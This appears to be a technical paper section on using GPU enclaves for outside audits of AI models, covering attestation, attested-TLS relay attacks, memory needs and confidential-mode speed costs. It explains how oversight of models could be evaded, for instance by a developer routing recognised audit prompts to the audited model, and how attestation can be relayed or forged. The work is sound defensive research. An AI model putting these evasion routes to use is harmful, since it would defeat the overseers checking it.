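A hash identifies a file but doesn't show what the file does. Suppose the developer publishes the source code of the egress gate, and the overseer reads and approves it. The enclave runs a compiled program, and the program's hash alone doesn't show that it was built from the approved source. The overseer could compile the source and compare hashes, but ordinary build tools insert timestamps and other incidental details, so two honest builds of the same code often have different hashes. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file with the same hash.

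Few systems let an outsider rebuild an entire AI service from source and check it bit for bit. *OpenPcc* compares six earlier designs, three from companies and three from academics, using public material. None of them allows this. Apple publishes the software images its servers run but only part of the code and build process. Google's and Anthropic's designs have neither public programs nor public source code. The paper gives its own design full marks on every property, so its ratings may be biased, but the earlier designs do not allow a full rebuild and check. Trail of Bits also found that outsiders could not yet fully reproduce Meta's images.

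Some of the code in an audit will probably stay secret, including the developer's software for running its model. A reviewer whom both sides trust could read that code, build it and sign the hash. Alternatively, a separate enclave could build the code and sign a statement linking the hash of the source to the hash of the program. Neither approach helps with NVIDIA's closed firmware, for which the only reference values are NVIDIA's own.

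### What can go wrong after a valid report

Attestation lets the owner of a workload check its initial state (Köpsell, Ruzhanskiy and colleagues, 2025). If an attacker later exploits a bug to take over the running software, a new report would confirm that the machine is still reachable and its keys still work, but the launch measurements would still describe the original software.

An auditing agent makes this gap wider than usual, because it writes new code as it works. Nobody can put the hash of a script in a manifest before the agent has thought of it. The measured software could keep a running record of the scripts, with

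$$L_i = H(L_{i-1}\,\|\,s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th script and $L_i$ depends on every script up to that point. The final value could go into a closing report. With the scripts themselves, an agreed reviewer could later confirm that nobody had removed or altered any. But an attacker who controlled the recording software could stop adding entries, so the sandbox around the scripts matters more than the record.

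Software can also be faulty from the start. Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system, eight of them severe. In one, the virtual machine read a configuration file after the processor had taken its measurements. A malicious insider could have used the file to load extra code that copied every message to another server. In another, the host could have supplied false tables describing the machine's hardware, including invented devices with access to protected memory. The attestation report would have looked valid in both cases.

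Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems and partly fixed four before launch, and left eight that Trail of Bits rated low-severity or informational. This is a good reason to have outsiders audit the enclave's software before anyone audits a model. It also suggests that reviewers should test the system with deliberately bad inputs, which Trail of Bits thinks would have caught many of the problems. An attestation report can also be false if someone has tampered with the hardware. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed this by forging reports from Intel TDX.

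### Connecting the audited model to the one in use

A matching $h_T$ doesn't show that the public gets the same model. The best evidence would come from attesting the production servers as well. If they ran in enclaves and included the hash of their weights in their reports, the overseer could compare it with $h_T$. Meta's WhatsApp system does some of this. Meta submits a hash of each model to a log maintained by Cloudflare, an outside company. The servers load only models with a valid log entry, and they include proof of the entry in their attestation evidence. In principle, an auditor who had examined a model could use its hash to check whether the servers were still running it.

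Users still have to take some things on trust. A user's phone checks only the front-end enclave, which then checks the servers that run the model. Meta keeps the models private, so researchers can't inspect them as they can the programs. Cloudflare keeps the log as a simple list rather than a ledger designed to let anyone detect tampering.

Before serving a model, developers often compress its weights or rearrange them for particular GPUs. Even a trivial rearrangement changes the file's hash, so the production hash may not match the audited one. Where possible, it is better for the overseer to audit the exact files used in production, because compression can slightly change a model's behavior. Otherwise, the conversion program could run in an enclave and produce a signed statement that it converted the audited weights into the serving weights. The comparison should also include system prompts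 and filters, which shape what users see. Meta logs its prompts and some of its filter thresholds separately from the model.

Attesting some servers doesn't rule out the use of unattested ones. A developer could send most customers to attested machines and a favored few to unattested ones. Customers whose software checks the attestation report would notice, but the company's staff might be using a model that no outsider connects to. For internal use, an assessor inside the company could examine how it routes requests and what its servers load.

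If the production servers are not attested, the overseer could send the same prompts to the public service and to the enclave, then compare the answers or, preferably, the token probabilities. This could expose a crude model substitution, but a careful developer could evade the test by recognizing the comparison prompts and routing them to the audited model. Small differences would also be hard to interpret, because the same weights can give slightly different results on different hardware.

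### When the report comes from another machine

The developer and the overseer usually check the enclave over a network. They would encrypt the connection with TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so they can check both the connection and the enclave. In 2026, researchers showed that many versions of attested TLS don't reliably establish that the report comes from the machine at the other end of the connection.

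*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes diversion attacks, in which a connection meant for one server ends up at another, compromised one. It identifies them in Intel's version of attested TLS and in a draft standard. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) describes relay attacks, in which the attacker passes off another machine's genuine attestation report as its own. The relay attacks worked even on a protocol in which the diversion attacks had already been fixed.

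The simplest relay attack, sketched in slides by Sardar (2026), defeats a design that relies on a nonce alone. The client connects to the attacker and sends a nonce. The attacker forwards the nonce to a real enclave, gets back a fresh and valid report, and passes it to the client. The client accepts the report and starts sending secrets to the attacker.

Designers can make this harder by putting the server's public key in the report, as Meta does. The attacker then also needs the enclave's private key to complete the handshake. Software inside the virtual machine holds that key, so a bug or a side channel might reveal it. Poor random numbers could also make it guessable. Sardar and colleagues cite certain AMD processors that could return insufficiently random values while signaling success.

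The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols, to test seven ways of tying the report to the connection during the handshake. None prevented relay attacks. Four used a single value: the random number that TLS already sends, a separate nonce for attestation, a value that TLS derives early in the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three used different combinations of the last three values.

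Sardar and colleagues trace the weakness to the lack of a secret shared only by the two ends of the connection. Suppose that in a Diffie-Hellman exchange the client's secret is $a$, the enclave's is $b$ and the attacker's is $m$. The attacker shares $g^{am}$ with the client and $g^{mb}$ with the enclave. If the enclave's report includes a value computed from $g^{mb}$, the client can compare it with one computed from $g^{am}$ and see that they differ. The two sides can only make this comparison properly once the handshake has produced the final keys, so the researchers recommend attesting afterwards.

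In an audit, the key to the weights might travel over such a connection. One successful relay could then give an attacker who also had the encrypted file a permanent copy of the model. The attack on the key-based designs requires a stolen private key, which is hard to get, but in some systems the attacker would not have to steal anything from the machine in use. Before version 1.16.0, Edgeless Systems' Contrast accepted a valid report from any machine with the right software and firmware (OffSeq, *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks*, 2026). An attacker who could intercept the traffic could therefore break one server of their own and use it to impersonate the enclave.

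The flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. According to Securitricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), the entry covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system, on both AMD and Intel processors. Sardar and colleagues found the same weakness in Contrast, in software from the company Privasys, in a project of the Confidential Computing Consortium (an industry group) and in Meta's updated specification. They argue that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing because published hardware attacks have lower severity scores or none. The comparison is unreliable because the scoring system gives less weight to attacks that require physical access, and chip makers often decline to register those attacks, which they consider out of scope.

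Several developers responded by moving attestation out of the handshake. Cocos AI did so in version 0.9.0, as its *Beyond the Identity Crisis* explains, and Privasys followed in September. The Consortium's project archived its code in July. The next day, a vulnerable draft was withdrawn at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. The IETF's new working group on attested TLS has to analyze its protocols formally, and Sardar (2026) says it is the first IETF group whose charter requires this.

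In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. Meta's October white paper describes reports tied to a nonce and a public key, but not to any value derived from the connection's shared secret. Meta also logs the certificates of its authorized processors. This should stop an attacker from using a report from an outside machine, but not an attacker who has stolen a key from an enclave on an authorized machine.

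Vendors dispute the scope of the finding. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the flaw breaks one way of connecting an attestation report to a network session but leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. He is right, though his company, Anjuna, sells an alternative. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a repair inside TLS, which attests that the current connection's key material originated in the protected machine. It would require no changes to existing applications or TLS software.

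An audit can check hardware more strictly than a messaging service with millions of users can. The two sides could inspect the server when it arrives, record the identities of its processor and GPUs, and reject attestation reports from any other chips. They should still perform attestation after the handshake, since an attacker might steal a connection key from the inspected server.

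## Spreading a frontier model over many GPUs

Frontier models are too large for a single GPU, so a developer has to divide the weights among several. The GPUs exchange data constantly while the model runs, and an enclave has to protect those exchanges too. The number of GPUs an audit needs depends mainly on memory.

### How much memory an audit needs

A model with $N$ parameters, each stored in $b$ bytes, fits on $n$ GPUs if

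$$Nb + S \le nm$$

where $m$ is the memory of each GPU and $S$ is the space the model needs while it works. Developers usually store a parameter in two bytes, one byte or half a byte. Fewer bytes save memory but lose some precision.

GLM-5.1, an open-weight model that researchers have used in an enclave audit experiment, has about 744 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 744 GB. The H200, a Hopper GPU with more memory than the H100, has 141 GB of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128 GB. After the weights are loaded, 384 GB is left for $S$. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 1,488 GB and don't fit on the server.

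Leading developers rarely publish the sizes of their best models, so the larger examples here are hypothetical. NVIDIA uses a two-trillion-parameter model in performance projections for its newest racks, and the five-trillion-parameter example allows for growth in model size.

| Parameters | Half a byte each | One byte each | Two bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 744 billion | 372 GB | 744 GB | 1,488 GB |
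| 2 trillion (hypothetical) | 1,000 GB | 2,000 GB | 4,000 GB |
| 5 trillion (hypothetical) | 2,500 GB | 5,000 GB | 10,000 GB |

The Blackwell B300 has 288 GB of memory, according to *Secure AI*, a product page from the server maker Supermicro. Eight of them have 2,304 GB, which could hold the two-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter with about 300 GB to spare, but not the five-trillion-parameter model even at half a byte. At one byte, the larger model would need 18 B300s for its weights alone. The developer could fit a model onto fewer GPUs by lowering its precision, but the overseer would want to test it at the precision customers get.

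A model can quickly use up 300 GB of working memory. As it writes, it stores two sets of numbers (keys and values) for every token so far, in every layer, to avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token. A model with 100 layers that stores 1,024 keys and 1,024 values per token in each layer, at one byte each, would need about 205 KB per token, or 20 GB for a 100,000-token conversation. The server could run about 14 such conversations at once.

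Recording activations takes even more memory. If each layer of that model passes on 16,000 numbers of two bytes each, a full record takes 3.2 MB per token. A 100,000-token conversation would produce 320 GB, more than all the spare memory. The auditing agent would have to record only a few layers, or run its probes as the model computes and keep only their results.

Some white-box tests also train the model further. Ordinary training stores a gradient for every weight, which takes another 4,000 GB for two trillion parameters at two bytes each. That would not fit on eight B300s, so the overseer would have to train a small add-on to the model instead.

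The auditing agent needs its own GPUs. If it is as large as GLM-5.1, its weights take up 744 GB. Four B300s have 1,152 GB, which leaves about 400 GB for working memory, so one eight-GPU server could hold both the agent and a target model of the same size. A two-trillion-parameter target would need all eight GPUs, because seven would have only 16 GB left after loading its weights, and the agent would then need a second server.

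### What passes between the GPUs

Each layer of a model multiplies its input by large tables of weights. Two GPUs can share a multiplication by each storing half of the table $W$ and taking the matching half of the input $x$:

$$xW = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$$

One GPU computes $x_1W_1$ and the other computes $x_2W_2$. They then exchange results and add them. The next step can't start until they finish, so a model with 100 layers needs at least 100 exchanges for each new token. Many large models also divide some layers into "experts" on different GPUs, and send each token's activations to whichever experts should process them.

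The weights therefore stay in place, and the activations move between GPUs. Both sides have reason to protect the activations, which might reveal the overseer's prompts and parts of the weights.

The GPUs normally exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, and NVSwitch chips, which join many NVLink connections. Ordinary networking is a poor substitute. *The Serialized Bridge* reports that when NVLink was turned off, the GPUs fell back to a network connection that carried about 10 MB per second. With NVLink on, two GPUs in an enclave exchanged data about 50,000 times as fast.

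### A single confidential GPU

In NVIDIA's simplest arrangement, a confidential virtual machine gets one GPU. The trusted computing base, everything that must behave correctly for the protection to hold, then contains:

- the processor and its firmware;
- all the software in the virtual machine, including NVIDIA's driver;
- the GPU and its firmware.

The host's software is outside the trust boundary. The PCIe link is also outside it, because encryption protects the data crossing the link. The GPU exchanges no data with other GPUs, and the researchers had to disable NVLink in the virtual machine before programs could use a single B300 in this way.

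At one byte per parameter, a B300 can hold a model with about 250 billion parameters, plus a little working memory. A frontier target model is probably too large to fit, but an auditing agent might fit.

### Protected PCIe on Hopper

Protected PCIe is NVIDIA's mode for Hopper servers with eight GPUs and four NVSwitch chips. One virtual machine gets all twelve chips. Data is encrypted between the virtual machine and the GPUs, but the GPUs send one another unencrypted data over NVLink. NVIDIA wrote in its announcement of the mode that it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance.

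The links between the GPUs are protected because a single tenant (the customer using the machine) has every GPU and switch, so no other customer's program can reach those links.

The trusted computing base now includes eight GPUs, four switches and the firmware of each. The GPUs and switches all produce attestation evidence, so a tenant can check them. The tenant also has to trust the NVLink connections, because anyone who tapped one could read the data.

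Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that devices for recording PCIe traffic are common in the industry. A device for tapping NVLink inside a server would probably have to be custom-built, so NVLink poses a smaller risk than an unencrypted PCIe link would. But a developer that owns the server would have physical access and a motive to tap NVLink, since the activations it carries could reveal the overseer's secret tests.

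Protected PCIe also makes the target model and the auditing agent share a virtual machine. GLM-5.1, stored at one byte per parameter, would leave 384 GB free on eight H200s, enough for an agent of perhaps 200 billion parameters and some working memory for both models. But only software inside the virtual machine would prevent the agent from accessing the target's weights.

### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

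Blackwell GPUs have circuits that encrypt and decrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed. An NVIDIA representative explained this on the company's developer forum, in the thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Encrypted links let several tenants share the switches without trusting one another, so the host can divide a server into partitions.

In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described confidential virtual machines with up to eight Blackwell GPUs and encrypted NVLink, but NVIDIA's release notes for driver version 580 listed only single-GPU support for Blackwell. A forum user who assigned eight GPUs to a confidential virtual machine found that NVLink didn't show up. NVIDIA's representative replied that support was coming, and a user later confirmed that it worked on servers with eight B200s and driver version 590.

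By July 2026, NVIDIA listed the feature for both the B200 and the B300. It had also tested Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, in confidential mode on a B300 server. At the one-byte precision NVIDIA used, the weights take up 397 GB, which is too much for one GPU, so at least two must have shared them. The test is useful evidence that a large model can run across several confidential GPUs, though it comes from the company that sells them.

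The host sets up partitions with an NVIDIA program called Fabric Manager. On the B300 server in *The Serialized Bridge*, the program offered 15 partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four each, four with two each and eight with one each. Switching a partition on or off took 10 to 20 seconds. A tenant can't have five or six GPUs. GLM-5.1 at two bytes per parameter would need six B300s, so a tenant running it would get all eight.

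For each partition, the trusted computing base includes the processor, the virtual machine's software, and the partition's GPUs with their firmware. Encryption is meant to remove the NVLink wiring from that base. The software that sets up the switches is a harder case because it runs on the host.

Partitions could help keep the auditing agent away from the weights. The target model could run in one virtual machine on four GPUs, and the agent in another on the other four. The agent could not then read the target's memory directly. It would have to request activations from a program in the target's virtual machine, which both sides could review beforehand. The activations would have to pass between the machines over an encrypted connection, which would slow white-box work.

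Not all of NVIDIA's software allows this. According to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, its design for confidential containers requires every GPU on the host to go to the same confidential virtual machine. The document lists multi-GPU support for the B200 but doesn't list the B300 at all. An audit that used separate partitions would need ordinary confidential virtual machines and software that could assign partitions to them.

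### Independent tests on the B300

Hang Yin and Kevin Wang of Phala, a confidential computing company, tested the partitions in *The Serialized Bridge*. They had temporary access to a server with eight B300s and believe they published the first measurements of confidential partitions on this hardware.

In the first test, a confidential virtual machine had two GPUs. The driver reported that NVLink encryption was on, each GPU could access the other's memory, and data copied from one to the other at 510.4 GB per second. That is about 45 times the speed one program achieved between the virtual machine and a GPU, where data passes through the bounce buffer. Once a model's weights are on the GPUs, an enclave can therefore run the model without sending traffic between GPUs through the bounce buffer, the slowest part of the system.

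Supermicro gives NVLink's speed on this type of server as 1.8 TB per second counting both directions, or 900 GB per second each way. The measured 510 GB per second is about 57% of that one-way rate. Encryption may account for some of the difference, but Yin and Wang didn't run the same copy with confidential mode off, so its share is unknown. The 510 GB figure also comes from a single run.

They then started two confidential virtual machines at once, with two GPUs each. Each could see its own two GPUs but no others, and neither could see the network devices that the host uses to manage the switches. In an earlier trial, two virtual machines with four GPUs each also started side by side, and the GPUs in both passed attestation. These results show that the partitions separate tenants in normal operation. Yin and Wang report no attempt to break through the partitions, so it remains unclear whether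 a hostile tenant could.

The researchers tested larger partitions much less. A software problem prevented them from running any computation on the four-GPU partitions, although all the GPUs reported working connections. On the eight-GPU partition, a Fabric Manager bug on the host limited them to checking the layout of the links. They also didn't test collective operations, in which all the GPUs combine their results at once, as happens when GPUs share a model's layers.

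A two-trillion-parameter target would need an eight-GPU enclave, and there is less independent evidence for this configuration than for any other. It probably works, given NVIDIA's documentation and the forum user's report. But an audit team should run its own multi-GPU tests with an open model before a developer sends any secret weights.

### The program that sets up the switches

The switches need routing tables that determine where data from each GPU can go. On a B300 server, Fabric Manager and a related program write these tables before the tenant's virtual machine starts. Both programs run on the host.

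The tenant can verify the processor, the GPUs and their confidential mode, and can see the state of the links from inside the virtual machine. Yin and Wang found that the tenant can't verify which version of Fabric Manager set up the partition, how the operator configured it, or what the routing tables contain. A valid set of attestation reports therefore doesn't cover all of the system that connects the GPUs. Using a single GPU avoids the problem because it doesn't involve the switches between GPUs. Protected PCIe reduces the problem because the switches belong to the tenant and provide their own attestation evidence.

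The harm a dishonest host operator could do depends on how the GPUs get their NVLink encryption keys. If only the GPUs in a partition have the keys, a false route could send data to the wrong GPU, but that GPU couldn't read it. This could disrupt the audit, but the operator could already do that by turning off the power. If Fabric Manager or the switches help to distribute the keys, the operator might be able to read the traffic. In the forum thread, a user who looked for public documentation of NVLink encryption couldn't find any. Researchers could investigate by giving a test partition a false route and examining what arrives at the other end.

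The eight-GPU partition would remove most of the danger, because no other tenant's GPU would be connected to the switches. Separate partitions for the target model and the auditing agent would be more exposed. If the developer ran the host, it would control the routes between its model's GPUs and those of the overseer's agent. The overseer would gain less from the separation than the developer, at least until someone shows that the keys are safe.

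Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that tenants can attest, and signing the routing tables. In their tests, outdated partition records on the host caused errors inside the tenants' virtual machines, so even an honest operator could spoil a long audit by mistake.

### Racks of 72 GPUs

A five-trillion-parameter model needs more than one eight-GPU server. NVIDIA sells a larger system, the GB300 NVL72 rack, in which NVLink connects 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the generation that includes the B300. The rack also has 36 NVIDIA Grace processors. At 288 GB per GPU, it has 20,736 GB of GPU memory. It could hold the hypothetical model at two bytes per parameter, with more than 10,000 GB left for the auditing agent and recorded activations. According to NVIDIA, Blackwell racks already support many of the largest AI deployments, so an overseer who wants to test a model as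 customers use it may need such a rack.

NVIDIA extended its confidential computing support to Grace Blackwell racks on October 21, 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Google Cloud extended its support to its A4X Max machines, which use the GB300 NVL72. On the same day, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets an AI developer run its software directly on a dedicated server in someone else's data center.

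It isn't clear that these racks can run confidential virtual machines. Their Grace processors are Arm chips, so they have neither Intel TDX nor AMD SEV-SNP. Arm has its own technology for confidential virtual machines, but the Grace processor in NVIDIA's earlier Grace Hopper chip didn't support it. Supermicro advertises confidential virtual machines for both its B300 servers and its GB300 racks, but says the processor's part of the protection comes from Intel's or AMD's technology, which only the servers can use.

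If the racks offer only the bare-metal arrangement, they would suit a developer renting space from Google better than they would suit an audit. NVIDIA's design doesn't protect data from the tenant's administrators, so they could see the overseer's probes if the developer were the tenant, or the developer's weights if the overseer were the tenant. The two sides would need a third party that both trust to run the host.

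The next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server* (2026) reports that NVIDIA announced it at the CES trade show in January 2026, with partners due to offer it in the second half of the year. VentureBeat reported that the rack encrypts every connection among the processors and GPUs, and called it the first platform to extend confidential computing across a whole rack. NVIDIA describes the rack as one security domain that also includes the interconnects, but doesn't explain there whether a tenant can verify how the switches are set up. That would matter even more with 72 GPUs than with eight.

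Vera Rubin racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle in July, according to *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026). *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that CoreWeave was offering them in its cloud by October.

That doesn't show that customers can turn on confidential mode across an entire rack. NVIDIA described encrypted NVLink for Blackwell before its drivers supported it, and the same could happen with Rubin. Sina's October list of newly supported systems includes servers with eight Rubin GPUs but not the Vera Rubin NVL72, which may have been supported already or may not have been ready. As of early December 2026, no independent test of confidential mode seems to have appeared for either the Grace Blackwell or the Vera Rubin rack, so the claims about protection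 across 72 GPUs are backed only by NVIDIA and its partners.

The eight-GPU Rubin servers may be useful for audits sooner. They have x86 processors, the type made by Intel and AMD, so they should be able to use the confidential virtual machines that already work with Blackwell.

### Joining several servers

The developer could spread a model over several networked eight-GPU servers instead of using a rack. Each server would have its own confidential virtual machine. The virtual machines would check one another's attestation reports, agree on keys and encrypt everything they sent, so the network and its switches could stay outside the trusted computing base.

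To send activations to another server, a GPU would encrypt them and pass them to its virtual machine through the bounce buffer. The virtual machine would decrypt them, encrypt them again for the network and pass them to the network card. The receiving server would do the same in reverse. Some network cards can encrypt traffic themselves, which is faster, but such a card would receive the activations unencrypted. Both sides would then have to trust the card and find a way to attest it.

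Dividing every layer across servers would send data along this route hundreds of times per token, so it would be better to give each server a block of consecutive layers. Three B300 servers have 6,912 GB of memory, enough for the five-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter and about 1,900 GB of working memory. Each token's activations would then cross between servers only twice, with 32 KB per crossing (16,000 numbers of two bytes each). The delay at each crossing might be a problem, but the amount of data shouldn't be, because even the roughly 11 GB per second that Yin and Wang measured from a virtual machine to a GPU could carry about 350,000 tokens per second.

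Yin and Wang did not cover links between servers, which they left to future work. These links include InfiniBand, a fast type of network common in AI data centers. An audit team could try the three-server design with an open model, and would need to test key release as well as speed. The developer's key service would have to check three processors and 24 GPUs before releasing any of the weights. It would also have to confirm that all three virtual machines belonged to the same audit, since one compromised server could expose a third of the model and every prompt that passed through it.

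## What confidential mode costs in speed

A GPU in confidential mode does arithmetic at almost its normal speed, but every command or piece of data that crosses an encrypted link takes longer. The table shows the difference on NVIDIA's B300. The arithmetic and copying figures come from Yin and Wang's *The Serialized Bridge*. The times for launches, the commands that each tell a GPU to run one operation, come from *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), a study by the enclave vendor Tinfoil.

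| Task on a B300 | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Confidential ÷ normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying large matrices | 1,574 trillion operations per second | 1,570 trillion operations per second | 0.998 |
| Copying data from the processor to the GPU | 55.5 GB per second | 11.3 GB per second | 0.20 |
| Launching one operation | 7.4 microseconds | 26 microseconds | 3.5 |

Yin and Wang also had the GPU run 96,000 multiplications in a row without waiting for the processor. That took 7.03 seconds in normal mode and 7.04 in confidential mode. A test of the GPU's own memory ran 9% slower in confidential mode. Yin and Wang don't explain why, but the loss is small next to the 80% drop in copying speed.

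### The cost of launching operations

The processor directs the GPU by sending it one launch after another, and a model needs hundreds or thousands of operations each time it runs. Suppose it takes 500 separate launches to produce a token. With Verma and Drean's times, the launches take

$$500 \times 7.4\ \mu\text{s} = 3.7\ \text{ms}$$

in normal mode and

$$500 \times 26\ \mu\text{s} = 13\ \text{ms}$$

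in confidential mode. If the GPU had to wait for every launch, a single conversation could run at no more than 270 tokens per second normally, and 77 in confidential mode.

Programmers call this eager mode. The alternative is a CUDA graph, in which the software records the whole sequence once and then replays it with one command. The 500 operations then need only one launch, which takes roughly 26 microseconds. A longer graph takes only slightly longer to launch. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026) found that in normal mode, launching a graph of 2,000 operations took 5.9 microseconds, compared with 1.9 for a graph of one.

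The extra 9.3 milliseconds in the example is an upper estimate of the delay in an ordinary AI service. The processor can send launches ahead while the GPU is busy with earlier operations. If each operation takes the GPU 30 microseconds, a new launch every 26 microseconds is fast enough, and the slower launches add almost no time. Most serving programs (the software that runs a model for its users) also use CUDA graphs by default, and one pass through the model can produce a token for each of many users.

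Launching GPU kernels takes noticeable time even in normal mode. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter model on an H100 with one request at a time. CUDA graphs made each step 1.26 times as fast, saving about a fifth of the time, though some of that saving came from reducing other software overhead.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Khan, Asad and Grunseid of the vendor Confidential AI, reports how CUDA graphs affect speed in confidential mode. The test ran a simple imitation of a language model, which needs about 181 launches per step, on a B200. In eager mode, a step took 2.6 milliseconds normally and 6.4 milliseconds in confidential mode. As a single CUDA graph, it took 2.5 milliseconds normally and 2.6 milliseconds in confidential mode.

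The eager result works out to about 20 extra microseconds per launch, although the same paper found that a launch on its own takes only 12 microseconds longer. So a program made of many short operations can lose as much time as the 500-launch example suggests, and possibly more on a large machine. When Khan and colleagues put all eight GPUs in one confidential partition, each launch took about 31 microseconds, which would bring the example to 15.5 milliseconds. Verma and Drean saw a similar jump between one Blackwell GPU and two, but not on Hopper, and could not explain it.

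Real serving programs fall between eager mode and a single graph. vLLM, a popular one, breaks its graph at every attention layer, and Khan and colleagues counted about 185 launches per step. In Verma and Drean's tests, forcing vLLM into eager mode added another 25 to 35 percentage points of delay. This affects audits because some tools for reading activations require eager mode.

### Waiting for small copies

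After each step, the GPU copies the new tokens back to the processor, which uses them to prepare the next step. Normally the serving program requests this copy and does other work while it runs. In confidential mode, the data has to pass through the bounce buffer, and the program often can't continue until the copy finishes. The GPU sits idle while the program waits, even though the tokens take up only a few bytes.

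Khan and colleagues measured the slowdown on a B200 with Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the standard version of SGLang, another serving program. With 64 requests at once, confidential mode reduced throughput by 39%, from 11,137 tokens per second to 6,805. GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57%, and power use also fell because an idle GPU draws less.

Sending the copies in parallel doesn't help. Yin and Wang found that a 32-byte copy took 40 microseconds in confidential mode when one stream of copies was running, and 39 when sixteen were. By default, vLLM tries to overlap its copies with other work, so they turned this feature off:

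| vLLM on one B300, 128 requests at once | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap on (default) | 4,522 tokens per second | 3,550 tokens per second |
| Overlap off | 4,153 tokens per second | 4,104 tokens per second |

Changing this one setting recovered 57% of the loss. With overlap off in both modes, confidential mode was only about 1% slower.

A better repair keeps the overlap but moves the waiting to a separate thread, so the main program can continue. With 512 simultaneous requests, Yin and Wang's version raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 in normal mode. That is 92% of normal speed and closes about half the gap, although Yin and Wang write in their abstract that the repair recovers up to 92% of the gap. They lost access to the machine before they could repeat the test.

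Khan and colleagues report that a similar repair, together with CUDA graphs, cut the speed loss on one GPU to under 1%. The improvement is probably real but smaller than these figures imply, because they measured the 39% loss on a model with 8 billion parameters and the loss of under 1% on one with 72 billion. The larger model keeps the GPU busy for longer at each step, so it would probably have lost less speed even without the repair.

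The two teams disagree about why vLLM slows down. Khan and colleagues multiply 185 launches by 12 microseconds and get almost exactly the delay they measured, but later in the paper they attribute the same result to the waiting copies. Yin and Wang traced nearly all of their delay to 1,138 small copies, each taking 44 times as long as normal. Yin and Wang's explanation seems stronger for vLLM with CUDA graphs, because the loss almost disappeared when they turned overlap off, even though the launches remained. Launches probably matter more in Khan and colleagues' test, which had only eight requests at once and therefore shorter steps.

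### Why published figures range from 1% to over 100%

Most published measurements come from companies that sell confidential computing. The exception in the table is *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), a July study from Mozilla and its subsidiary Anonym. The table gives every result as lost throughput.

| Study | GPUs and model | Load | Serving software | Throughput lost | Sells confidential computing? |
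|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 server, Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 4–256 requests at once | SGLang with patches | 1–7.5% | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues, tuned | 4 or 8 B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion) | 32 requests at once | SGLang with patches | 1.5% on four GPUs, about 3% on eight | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues, standard | 1 B200, Qwen3 (8 billion) | 16–64 requests at once | Standard SGLang | 34–39% | Yes |
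| Yin and Wang | 1 B300, four models (26–35 billion) | 128 requests at once, where stated | Standard vLLM | 13–27% | Yes |
| Verma and Drean, one GPU | 1 B300, Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 8 requests at once | Standard vLLM | 11–22% | Yes |
| Verma and Drean, eight GPUs | 8 B300s, Kimi K2.6 | 1–32 requests at once | Standard vLLM | 30–48% | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100, Mistral (7 billion) and Qwen3 (30 billion) | 5 or 10 requests per second | Not named | 15–17% | No |

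Software explains much of the spread. The losses of a few percent come from programs adapted to confidential mode. Verma and Drean saw the delay fall to about 1% with TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own serving program. Schambach and colleagues reported an overhead of 35% to 63% with an early-2025 version of the same program on an H200, although they also used a smaller model.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the slowdown is calculated. If the time per token rises by a fraction $r$, throughput falls by $r/(1+r)$. Verma and Drean's worst result was a 118% increase in time per token, which means throughput fell by about 54%. Wang and colleagues reported throughput gaps of 18% and 21% as fractions of the slower, confidential speed. Dividing by normal speed instead gives the 15% and 17% in the table. Schambach and colleagues seem to have also divided by the confidential speed, in which case their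 losses relative to normal speed were about 26% to 39%.

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance in confidential mode. Its own results reach 98% in only two of 14 settings and average about 96%. The loss is still small, but the average is the better figure for planning an audit.

A model's total size can also be a poor guide to how much speed it loses in confidential mode. Wang and colleagues found a larger loss on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 than on the seven-billion-parameter Mistral, and suggested that larger models may need more spare capacity. But this Qwen3 model uses only about three billion parameters for each token, so it gives the GPU less work per token than Mistral does. Qwen3 reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with 40 in normal mode.

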